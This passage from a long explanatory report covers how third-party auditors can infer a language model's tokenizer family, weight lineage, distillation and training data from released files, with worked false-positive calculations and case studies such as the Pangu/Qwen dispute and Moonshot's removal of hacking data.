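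Hidden text is a smaller problem, because a fixed prefix cancels out in the subtraction, even one as long as the roughly 1,235 extra tokens Parikh found on every request to Grok 4.7. But the prefix can depend on what the investigator sends. One service for Kimi K2.5 charged 19 tokens more than its competitors for a plain question, but only one more when Parikh included a system prompt, probably because the system prompt replaced a hidden default. Investigators should therefore keep the layout of their requests the same and change only the test string.

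### New tokenizers

If a developer builds a new tokenizer for a model, the tokenizer no longer links that model to the developer's earlier ones. Anthropic seems to have done this with Claude Opus 4.7, which Willison (2026) believes was the first Claude model to change the tokenizer. If Anthropic had first offered that model under a code name, its token counts wouldn't have matched those of Claude Opus 4.6, and an investigator might have wrongly ruled Anthropic out.

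If a developer makes only a small change to its tokenizer, as with Pony Alpha's emojis, most counts stay the same and an investigator can still recognise the family. If the developer rebuilds the tokenizer completely, the counts may be no closer to those from its old tokenizer than to those from anyone else's. The one-word answers don't solve this problem, because Parikh's method also needs samples from the model to be recognised. If no candidate matches, the investigator can't tell a new company from an established one with a new tokenizer.

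## Establishing that one model was built from another's weights

Token counts can link an unnamed model to a vocabulary but can't show where its weights came from. If both models' weights are public, an auditor can compare them to test for lineage, the descent of one model's weights from another's through further training. Lineage matters mostly because of licences. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) notes that some developers have claimed they trained a model from scratch when they had only repackaged or fine-tuned a public one.

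Two models can resemble each other without sharing weights. For example, a developer can train one model (the student) on text that another model (the teacher) wrote, which is called distillation.

| Relationship | Example | Did one inherit the other's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared architecture | Llama 2 7B and OpenLLaMA 7B, which have the same layout but separate training runs | No |
| Shared training data | Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the Pile | No |
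| Distillation | DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on its answers | No |
| Lineage | Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B v1.5, a chat model fine-tuned from it | Yes |

A model can inherit weights from one model and learn from another by distillation. DeepSeek made the smaller R1 models this way, by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers.

### Why copied weights stay recognisable

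A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random weights. Many different sets of weights would work about equally well, and the random start strongly influences which one training reaches. Two runs on the same text therefore end up with very different weights. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already work, so it usually changes them only a little.

A model's origin can remain detectable even after long further training. The mathematics model Llemma was built by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of Llama 2's own training budget. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues could still link the two models with near certainty in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025).

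One obvious way to compare two models is to measure how closely their weights agree, position by position. This works for lightly modified copies but is easy to defeat, because the neurons in a layer have no natural order. Someone can swap neuron 5 with neuron 900, along with their connections, which moves the weights without changing what the model computes. Someone can also double the weights leading into part of a layer and halve the weights leading out. Both changes take little computation and no training.

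### A spectral fingerprint, step by step

Wang and colleagues' GhostSpec method measures quantities that these changes don't affect. It uses the attention mechanism, which has four matrices (grids of weights) in each layer. The query and key matrices determine how much each earlier token counts, and the value and output matrices determine what information the model takes from it.

The model multiplies the results from the query and key matrices together, so only their product matters. If each were a single number, a query weight of 6 and a key weight of 2 would give 12, and so would 12 and 1. With full matrices, someone can disguise the query matrix by multiplying it by a suitable matrix *P*, and then undo the effect in the key matrix. The product stays the same:

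$$(P W_q)^\top (P^\top)^{-1} W_k = W_q^\top P^\top (P^\top)^{-1} W_k = W_q^\top W_k$$

The same is true of the value and output matrices, with a disguise *C*:

$$(W_o C^{-1})(C W_v) = W_o W_v$$

GhostSpec then calculates each product's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in each of its main directions. Reordering the numbers in the model's internal representation changes the directions but not the amount of stretching, so the singular values stay the same after this change too.

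To compare two models, an auditor takes these steps:

1. Calculate the two products and their singular values for every layer of both models.
2. Keep only the largest singular values and rescale them to run from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning mainly affects the small ones.
3. Calculate the mean squared difference between each layer of one model and each layer of the other.
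4. Match the layers in order, with a penalty for skipping any. This makes it possible to compare models with different numbers of layers.
5. Average the differences over the matched layers to get *d*, and convert it into a similarity score:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(d - \tau)}}$$

Here τ is the difference at which the score falls to 0.5, and *k* sets how sharply it falls. With the researchers' settings, a perfect match scores about 0.976.

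These are some of the scores for Llama 2 7B, alongside those from a direct comparison of the weights:

| Compared model | Relationship to Llama 2 7B | GhostSpec | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Fine-tuned for chat | 0.976 | 0.999 |
| Llemma 7B | Long further training | 0.953 | 0.505 |
| Reordered copy | Disguised, same behaviour | 0.976 | 0.386 |
| Rescaled copy | Disguised, same behaviour | 0.976 | 0.597 |
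| Pruned copy | 70% of weights removed, then retrained | 0.965 | 0.783 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | Cut to about a fifth of the size, then retrained | 0.889 | 0.000 |
| Function-calling merge | Weights blended with another model's | 0.976 | 0.999 |
| Camelidae 8x7B | Expanded into a mixture of experts | 0.976 | 0.020 |
| OPT 6.7B | None | 0.503 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 0.000 | 0.000 |

GhostSpec identifies the disguised copies perfectly, as expected from the algebra, and it still works well after heavy pruning. The merged model is probably an easy case, because people usually merge models that already share a base. OPT's score of 0.503 is more worrying, since it shows that an unrelated model can score well above zero.

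Wang and colleagues tested 55 pairs, and their reported accuracy for this version of GhostSpec corresponds to one error. However, they chose the threshold on the same pairs, and only 17 or 18 of the pairs were unrelated. Even if none of those had been misclassified, the true false-positive rate could still be about 15%.

### Larger tests and deliberate disguise

Later work shows that a fingerprint can look more reliable in a small test than in a larger one. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses singular values, but takes them from the gate matrices, which control the flow of information through another part of each layer. On the first 29 pairs tested, every fine-tuned relative scored at least 0.97 and every unrelated model at most 0.23. On 120 pairs, with a threshold of 0.9, the method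 missed 10% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 4 of the 90 unrelated ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught between 43% and 83% of the related pairs, depending on how many singular values the researchers kept.

Someone who knows the method can also try to change the singular values themselves. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to do its task while moving its singular values as far as possible from the original's. They report that the values were difficult to change much without harming the model.

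He and colleagues measured how much a model's quality suffers when its weights are altered to hide their origin. They made a small change to the four strongest directions in a Qwen model's gate matrices, and its similarity to the original fell from 1.00 to 0.65. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 12%. A version of the change chosen to preserve quality lowered similarity to 0.89 and raised perplexity by only 3%. That similarity would fall just below a threshold of 0.9, so a determined developer could probably evade this fingerprint with a tolerable loss of quality. The auditor's best response is to use several fingerprints that depend on different weights.

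### Calculating the false-positive rate

A similarity of 0.95 means little until the auditor knows how often unrelated models score that high. The auditor can estimate this by testing many unrelated pairs. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) matches the neurons of two models before comparing their weights, and it classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs correctly. However, a test with only 90 unrelated pairs can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 3%.

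Zhu and colleagues found a way to calculate the rate without a collection of unrelated models, using the fact that the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Suppose neuron 17 in one model most resembles neuron 17 in the other, neuron 18 most resembles neuron 18, and so on for thousands of neurons. If the models had started from separate random weights, the numbers would match only by chance, because ordinary training treats all the neurons in a layer alike.

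The simplest version of the test shuffles one model's neurons *T* times and measures its similarity to the other model after each shuffle. Ignoring ties, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled copies more similar than the original}}{T + 1}$$

If the original beats all 99 shuffled copies, *p* is 0.01, meaning independent models would do this only once in 100 tests on average. A faster version pairs each neuron in one model with its best match in the other, then checks whether paired neurons tend to have similar index numbers. The correlation between these index numbers has a known distribution when the pairing is random, so the test can produce tiny p-values without millions of shuffles.

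The researchers tested 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. The faster test gave p-values of practically zero for all 69 related pairs. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, is related to Llama 2 70B.

The p-value is valid whatever text the models were trained on, which is a great advantage in a dispute. But a low p-value shows only that the weights are not independent. Two separate fine-tunes of Llama 2 would also produce one, and when one model was built from the other, the p-value doesn't show which came first. An auditor needs release dates or other records to establish that.

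Shuffling the neurons after fine-tuning defeats this test, so Zhu and colleagues designed a more robust one. It uses the gated layers found in many models, in which two matrices feed the same neurons. The test matches one model's neurons to the other's twice, once with each matrix's output. If the models are related, the two matchings should be the same, even if someone has reordered the neurons. The test also works on models with different architectures, and it identified which Llama 3.1 8B layers Meta had used to make Llama 3.2 3B. It still detected Vicuna's descent from Llama 2 after the researchers replaced any one of Vicuna's gated layers with a wider one trained from scratch.

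The more robust test has no mathematical guarantee, but its scores for 141 pairs of unrelated models were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as proper p-values would be. This is good evidence that a 5% threshold gives about 5% false positives, but 141 pairs are too few to confirm a false-positive rate of one in a billion.

### Tests that use only a model's outputs

Investigators can't compare weights if the suspected model is available only as a service, like Cursor's Composer 2. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this situation. The investigator sends short random prompts to the suspect, to its possible parent, and to a set of unrelated control models. The similarity of two models is the share of prompts for which they produce the same next token. If the suspect matches the possible parent significantly more often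 than it matches any of the controls, the investigator concludes that the suspect is descended from that parent.

In a test on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the method had a precision of 90 to 95%, so 5 to 10% of the matches it reported were wrong. It found 80 to 90% of the true descendants. Precision depends on how many of the tested pairs are related, so a larger share of the reported matches would be wrong when true descendants are rare.

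The test's p-values are also narrower in scope than those of Zhu and colleagues. They measure only whether the extra agreement could be an accident of which prompts the investigator chose. They can't rule out other causes, and the researchers themselves warn that training on similar data could produce false positives.

The more recent Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for shared mistakes. The name comes from the study of old manuscripts, in which scholars work out which copy descends from which by comparing inherited variations. The test builds its questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions:

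1. Put each question to the original model several times, with the answers in a different order each time.
2. Keep the questions on which it consistently and confidently picks the same wrong answer.
3. Remove those on which an unrelated model tends to make the same mistake.
4. Put the best 40 questions to the suspect, and measure how often it gives the original model's answers.

On 40 questions selected for Qwen2.5-7B, its chat version gave the same answer as Qwen2.5-7B to 39, and the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B did so for 10. On 40 random questions, the chat version matched 32 answers and Qwen3-1.7B matched 21.

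Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma had an AUC of 0.967 and caught 87.8% of the related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. When the researchers ran Nikolić and colleagues' method, it caught 19.4%. Much of this gap comes from formatting, because many of the original models received plain text while the suspects received text laid out as a chat. When every model received plain text, the older method had a higher AUC than Stemma (0.988 versus 0.965), but Stemma still caught more related pairs at the 1% false-positive rate.

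Stemma assumes that the suspect model's developer isn't trying to evade the test. Because MMLU is public, a developer could train a model to answer such questions differently. Stemma's benchmark also counts distillation as a way of deriving one model from another, so a high score may reflect distillation rather than copied weights.

### Shared data or shared weights

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show how hard it is to infer lineage from behaviour. They gave 32 open-weight models the openings of 250 sentences, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and recorded the 20 tokens each model ranked highest near its final layer. They measured the similarity of two models as the average overlap between their lists. Models with the same tokenizer overlap a little even on mismatched prompts, so the researchers also calculated a score that corrects for this.

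| Relationship | Pairs | Similarity | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned from a known base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Successive model generations from one company | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No known link | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The models with identical training data were three sizes of Pythia, which share no weights. They still resembled one another more than the fine-tuned models resembled their own base models. Treating a score of 0.39 as proof of copying would have wrongly identified the Pythia models as copies of one another.

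The ranking of the top two rows is less certain than it looks from the raw scores, because each row has only three pairs and the correction nearly closes the gap. All three fine-tuned models were DeepSeek-R1 distillations, which had changed a lot from their bases. An ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.81 against its base, far above the Pythia models. A very high score is therefore still decent evidence of lineage, but a moderate one could come from either cause.

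Training on the same data also made models from different companies more similar. Cerebras trained its GPT models on the Pile, as Pythia's developers did, but used a different tokenizer and training recipe. The corrected similarity between the two families was 0.35 at the final output, compared with 0.15 for models with no documented relationship. Shared knowledge can't fully explain such similarity, because two Pythia models already had a corrected similarity of 0.25 after less than 1% of training, when the correct answer was among either model's favoured tokens for only about 2% of the factual prompts.

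To establish that one model was built from another's weights, an investigator has to compare the weights themselves, because unrelated models can also have similar internal activity. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity of seven unrelated models as they processed the same 200 questions. Every pair had a similarity between 0.61 and 0.80, although an existing fingerprinting method treats anything above 0.5 as a sign of a relationship. Replacing the trained weights with random ones lowered the average from 0.69 to 0.46, so most of the similarity above the threshold came from training.

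Weight tests distinguish models that share weights from models that only share training data. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the OLMo architecture on the same dataset, but with different random starting weights and the text in a different order. They ran four tests at each of four points in training, and only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce. The runs stopped at 18 billion tokens, so they provide limited evidence about how the more robust test performs on fully trained models. For the tests with exact p-values, the low false-positive rate is mathematically guaranteed.

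### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), argued that Huawei had "upcycled" the Qwen model, converting it from an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and training it further.

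For each model, they calculated the standard deviation of the weights in the query, key, value and output attention matrices at every layer, which gives four curves running from the first layer to the last. The correlations between the two models' curves were 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They also found that a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller Qwen model kept similar curves.

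Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). According to The Decoder, Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend hardware. The Decoder also reports that HonestAGI's analysis had disappeared from GitHub.

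The accusers also cited a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reports. Huawei said it had referred to other open-source code in accordance with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but a developer can use the same code to train entirely new weights.

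The correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. The method reduces the millions of weights in each matrix to one number. If the spread of the weights changes smoothly from layer to layer, two curves can correlate strongly without any copying. Similar training recipes could also produce similar curves. HonestAGI's own results are some evidence of this, since some pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9, and developers normally train models of different sizes separately.

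A later paper, *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026), supports this doubt. It applied HonestAGI's measure to independently trained models and to models of different sizes from the same series, and the scores overlapped substantially, even around 0.92. The paper rescaled the scores, so that figure isn't directly comparable with Pangu's 0.927. Models that shared a base did score high, so the measure can detect copying, but a high score can have other causes.

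GhostSpec provides better evidence. Of the models Wang and colleagues compared, Pangu most resembled Qwen2.5-14B and a fine-tuned version of it, and had negligible similarity to unrelated models such as Llama 2 13B. They called this a potential connection that needed further evidence. That caution seems right, because GhostSpec's false-positive rate is uncertain and both methods use the same attention matrices, so an unusual coincidence in those matrices could affect both.

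Comparing tokenizers would have favoured Huawei, since Pangu's differs from Qwen's. HonestAGI could only guess that Huawei had replaced the tokenizer and reinitialized some embeddings. Both sets of weights are public, so anyone can investigate further. Zhu and colleagues' more robust test seems well suited because it works across different architectures and can be applied to individual layers. Huawei could also release checkpoints from the start of training, which should look random if it trained the model from scratch.

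### Evidence of distillation

If Huawei had instead trained a new model on Qwen's answers, none of the weight tests should have found a connection. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher if it started from its own random weights. A weight test that finds no connection therefore doesn't rule out distillation.

Similar outputs are ambiguous evidence of distillation. In the TokenPrint study, the closest match for the 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation was the 32-billion-parameter one, at 0.47, while the 14-billion-parameter model's true base scored 0.46. The two distillations had the same teacher but different starting weights. Their similarity doesn't isolate the teacher's influence, though, because both starting models came from the Qwen2.5 series and already had much in common.

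People also cite outputs that give a competitor's name as the model's own, which is weak evidence because the web contains a lot of text written by chatbots. A model could learn the name from that text without its developer ever querying the competitor.

The teacher's developer may have much better evidence in its server logs, which can show that one customer sent millions of prompts apparently designed to produce training data. Outsiders normally can't examine these logs, partly because they contain customers' private text. Even complete logs would show only that someone collected the answers, not that a particular model was trained on them. The student's training data could settle that, but its developer usually keeps the data private.

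The EU's disclosure form gives outsiders another source of information, but a completed form may not name the teacher model. For example, Mistral's form for Ministral 3 8B doesn't identify whose models generated the synthetic data Mistral got from third parties.

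## What a third-party audit can conclude from released files

An audit finding consists of a claim about a model and the error rate of the test behind it. If an auditor claims that a developer trained a model on a certain novel, readers need to know the test's false-positive rate and the kinds of models and text the auditor measured it on.

### Five kinds of claim

Released files support some kinds of claim much better than others:

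| Kind of claim | Example | What the files can support |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The developer trained on this novel | A firm finding if the model can reproduce long, rare passages; otherwise usually a weak one |
| Share | A third of the text was code | An estimate for the tokenizer corpus, with a margin of error in place of a false-positive rate |
| Lineage | This model descends from Llama 2 | A firm finding if both models' weights are public |
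| Absence | The training data contained nothing about cyberattacks | A refutation, or some support if the auditor knows how often the test detects such text |
| Procedure | The developer's crawlers obeyed websites that told them to keep out | Very little |

It is easy to mistake evidence for one kind of claim for evidence of another. If a newspaper extracts one of its articles from a model, it has evidence that the article was in the training data, but not that the developer crawled its website against its instructions. The developer could have found the same article in Common Crawl or on a site that had copied it. Similarly, the estimate that a third of GPT-4o's tokenizer corpus was code gives much weaker support to the claim that a third of the model's training corpus was code.

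### False alarms in a large search

Suppose a group of publishers asks an auditor to check 1,000 datasets, of which the developer used 20. The auditor's test detects 20% of the used datasets at a false-positive rate of 1%. That is about as well as Tong and colleagues' vocabulary test did when its comparison text came from a different collection. On average, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
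|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Not used | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 14 | 986 | 1,000 |

Ten of the 14 flags are wrong, even though the test wrongly flags only one unused dataset in a hundred. There are so many unused datasets that 1% of them outnumber the few correct detections. If *b* is the share of candidates that the developer used, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

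$$\frac{b\,t}{b\,t + (1-b)\,f} = \frac{0.02 \times 0.20}{0.02 \times 0.20 + 0.98 \times 0.01} \approx 0.29$$

If the developer had used 500 of the 1,000 datasets, the same test would return about 100 correct flags and five wrong ones, so about 95% of the flags would be correct. An auditor therefore has to say how the candidate datasets were chosen. A flag on Books3, which several developers are known to have used, is more credible than a flag on a website drawn from a long list.

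A stricter threshold helps only if the test still detects enough of the datasets that were used. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the auditor would expect about one false alarm among the 980 unused datasets, but if the true-positive rate fell to 5%, the auditor would also expect only one correct flag.

It is usually better to follow up the 14 flags with a second test that uses different evidence, such as extraction. If extraction detects 10% of used datasets and wrongly flags 0.1% of unused ones, any flag it confirms is very probably correct. But about two times in three, it would confirm none of the four flagged datasets that were actually used. The calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated, which won't be true for a website whose text other sites have copied widely.

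Auditors also need many controls to establish a low false-positive rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, an auditor needs to test about 300 datasets the model wasn't trained on and get no false positives. For 0.1%, the number is about 3,000. It may be hard to find that many controls when each is a dataset rather than a short passage.

### When a test finds nothing

In the example, 16 of the 986 unflagged datasets (1.6%) were used, compared with 2% of the whole list. A clean result therefore hardly changes the odds that a given dataset was used.

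An auditor can learn more by testing many passages from the same collection. If the test detects a share *t* of the passages that a model was trained on, and the passages are independent, the chance of missing all *n* of them is

$$(1-t)^n$$

If the developer had used the whole collection and the detection rate were 3%, an auditor testing 100 passages would detect none only about 5% of the time. Detecting none would therefore be decent evidence that the developer did not use the whole collection. At a detection rate of 0.5%, the auditor would detect none 61% of the time and would need to test about 600 passages for the same confidence.

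An auditor can estimate the detection rate only from similar text that the developer is known to have used, and an undocumented model comes with no record of such text. Even a convincing negative result shows only that the developer is unlikely to have used the whole collection. A few articles from it could still be in the training data.

AVID (2026), a public database of weaknesses in AI models, records a test for memorised *New York Times* text in Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, an older Moonshot model. The model passed all 30 trials. If each trial had a 1% chance of detecting an article from the training data, the model would pass all 30 about 74% of the time even if Moonshot had trained it on every article.

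In another AVID entry, the same model passed only 76 of 256 trials in a fill-in-the-blank test on literature. A model can learn about a book from reviews and study guides, so the 180 failures may not be the much stronger evidence they appear to be. Nobody can estimate the test's false-positive rate without results for books that the model can't have seen.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning environments while keeping general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

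As evidence, Moonshot reported scores on its own test of hacking ability. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how the test works. The model receives the source code and the compiled program for software with a recently disclosed flaw, such as the Linux kernel, along with a short hint. It then has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

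| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The useful comparison is between the two versions of K3.1 Pro. If they differ only in the removed data, the removal caused the difference in their scores, apart from chance. But chance may matter a lot here. All four percentages match a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 18, 17 and 7 solved. They would also fit 42 or 63 tasks, but no number below 21. If there were 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the removal, and the two versions' ranking might well have reversed in another run.

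If the difference is real, the score rose by 48 points from Kimi K3's instead of 57, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the gain. Maier reports that Moonshot had traced the model's growing hacking ability to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and security content in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The score of 81% could mean either that Moonshot removed both completely and the model learned most of what it needed from ordinary programming, or that the filter missed a lot of the material.

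The removal also covers less of the model's training than "training corpus" suggests. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so the model inherited whatever K3 had learned from security text in pretraining. Finding that K3.1 Pro had memorized an old hacking manual therefore wouldn't show that Moonshot's claim about the removal was false.

A low hacking score can have causes other than filtered training data. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats K3's weak results as support for US science adviser Michael Kratsios's allegation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable. A student model might well learn little about hacking from a teacher model that refuses to help with it. A developer could also train a model to refuse or fail hacking tasks without removing anything from its training data.

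Moonshot AI has put the weights on its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, so outsiders can run their own tests. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that the earlier model, Kimi K3, scored 32% on a different hacking test, ExploitBench, which gives them a baseline. But an ExploitBench score for K3.1 Pro would combine the effects of the filtering and of much more reinforcement learning. To separate them, an auditor would need the unfiltered version, which Moonshot tested but didn't release.

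With the weights alone, an auditor could try fine-tuning the model on a small amount of security material. Developers often try to train harmful abilities out of a model, but *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) notes that such abilities can return after fine-tuning on a few examples. If K3.1 Pro quickly reached the unfiltered version's score, that would suggest Moonshot had suppressed the ability. It wouldn't be conclusive, because a model that is good at programming might also learn quickly from security material it had never seen.

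An auditor could also test whether K3 reproduces security write-ups published after its pretraining data ended. If it reproduced a long, rare passage from one, the removal was incomplete. To verify the removal directly, the auditor would have to examine the mid-training data and the list of reinforcement-learning tasks before and after filtering, and confirm that Moonshot trained the released weights on the filtered versions.

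### Testing a training-data summary line by line

The forms that developers publish under EU law contain all five kinds of claim. For example, these are some of the statements in Mistral's summary for Ministral 3 8B:

| Statement | Could an outsider test it? |
|---|---|
| Mistral developed the model from Mistral Small 3.1 | Yes, by comparing the two models' weights |
| Data collection ended in July 2025 | Partly, since detailed knowledge of later events would contradict it |
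| The data includes Common Crawl | Partly, since the model may reproduce text from web pages, but the text could have come from another copy |
| Crawlers obeyed instructions to keep out | Hardly, for the same reason |
| Mistral trained on user data but let users opt out | Hardly, since a user could search only for their own messages, and most text leaves no detectable trace |
| Other Mistral models wrote some of the text | Weakly, from similarities in the models' output |
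| Third parties supplied data under agreements | No, since the files contain no contracts |
| The text came to more than 10 trillion tokens | No |
| Mistral removed duplicates and used safety classifiers | No |

Mistral's statement about the earlier model is the easiest to test because both sets of weights are public. Most of the other statements are about quantity or procedure, which leave little evidence in the files.

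Some statements about training data are so broad that no test could contradict them. Open Future quotes a disclosure in which Mistral says it trained a larger model on public information from the internet, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and users' input and output. Almost any text an auditor might extract would fit one of these categories. Google's list covers much the same sources and adds "other datasets", so proof that Google had used a particular novel would not show the list to be wrong.

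Auditors can check more when statements about training data are precise. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* says the group had asked the Commission to require exact figures on the size and composition of datasets. Auditors could at least compare exact proportions with an estimate from the tokenizer's vocabulary, though a mismatch might mean only that the tokenizer was trained on a different corpus from the model.

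### What the contents don't explain

Orr argues that knowing what is in a dataset does not necessarily make its developer accountable, because a list of contents gives little insight into why the developer included them or how anyone could contest the choice. In Orr's view, these reasons determine whose interests the developer protects. Developers build datasets through a series of improvised decisions, then document them as one tidy process. For example, a crawler needs rules for which pages to collect first. Orr cites research suggesting that such rules can favour older, well-linked English pages from institutions, but outsiders don't know which rules Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use.

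Released files can show what a training corpus lacked without showing why. If a tokenizer's vocabulary shows that a corpus contained hardly any Yoruba, the developer may have excluded Yoruba, set a quality filter that accidentally rejected it, or never thought about it. All three would produce the same merge list. Someone who wants the developer to change course needs to know which it was, and would have to see internal documents or talk to the people who made the decision.

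Many disputes about a model don't depend on why its developer acted as it did. An author who alleges copying needs to show that the developer copied the book, whatever the motive. Someone whose medical records appear in a model's output has a privacy complaint even if the records entered the training data by accident, and a company can breach a model's licence without meaning to. Casper and colleagues describe how researchers who examined public datasets directly found hateful and sexual material, including images of child abuse, that others had overlooked. The researchers could tell that the material should be removed without knowing why it was there.

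Orr's argument is strongest for complaints about fairness or judgement and weakest for complaints about the use of a particular text. But even finding that text may change nothing. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes an "outcome gap" between making developers disclose information and getting the results policymakers want, and draws on experience with nutrition labels to show how hard disclosure rules are to enforce. A sound audit finding can help enforce such a rule, but only if someone is willing and able to act on it.

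### Access to data and logs

Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the ability to fine-tune them. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including training data, code, settings and the results of internal tests.

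*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for an audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system and works whatever the system's design. Casper and colleagues consider it too weak, partly because the results depend heavily on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. This disagreement is largely settled for open-weight models, since everyone has white-box access, but auditors still lack outside-the-box information about the training data and procedures.

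With access to the training data, an auditor can search for a book directly instead of relying on a statistical test with a 20% detection rate. Showing that a book is absent also becomes feasible, although a simple search would miss translations, paraphrases and badly scanned copies. Logs can settle some questions about procedure, such as whether a crawler visited a site that had prohibited crawling.

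Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk:

- Auditors could work on the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites.
- The developer could give them a mock model and dataset on which to write their tests, then run the finished tests on the real ones.
- Contracts and law could impose duties of confidentiality and independence, as they do on financial auditors.

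These arrangements protect the developer from the auditor, but a developer could still show the auditor a cleaned copy of the data and keep the real one elsewhere.

### Proofs of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as a procedure by which a developer can convince an auditor that certain data produced certain weights. The developer gives the auditor a training transcript, which consists of the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training. The auditor then checks that these are consistent with one another.

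Before training, the developer calculates a hash of the dataset, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit. The developer then uses the hash to generate the random starting weights and the order of the data. This makes it very hard to invent a different dataset later that would lead to the same checkpoints.

The main check relies on the fact that a model fits a text best just after training on it. For a text *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the researchers measure memorisation as

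$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d$$

For each stretch of the data, this measure should peak at the checkpoint saved immediately after training on it. If it doesn't, the developer probably didn't train on that data at that point. The auditor can compute the new checks on 1% of the data, using about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The auditor can also repeat the training on suspicious stretches and see whether the weights reach nearly the same values, which takes additional compute.

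Choi and colleagues tried to fool the checks with a GPT-2 model of 124 million parameters, mainly in four ways:

| Deception | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| Joining checkpoints from two training runs, to hide the data behind the second | A large jump in the weights, after which the model showed no memory of the earlier data |
| Smoothing over the jump with blended checkpoints | No peak in memorisation at the blended checkpoints |
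| Training on extra data without reporting it | Larger changes in the weights than in neighbouring stretches, confirmed by repeating the training |
| Reporting data that the developer had skipped | Too many texts with little or no rise in memorisation |

The third deception is the most relevant to copyright. The memorisation check can't detect it, because the auditor doesn't have the hidden text. The weights still changed noticeably when the researchers added 5% of program code to one stretch of web text, but a single pirated book in a corpus of trillions of tokens would be a far smaller addition. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations.

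The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data. It therefore couldn't verify half of what Moonshot said about Kimi K3.1 Pro. To verify the other half, the transcript would have to start from Kimi K3's random initial weights, because otherwise the developer could have trained the model on anything beforehand. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to license training data, notes that a developer could similarly train on privately scraped text before using the trust's data. The paper also says commercial concerns would probably make developers reluctant to hand over transcripts.

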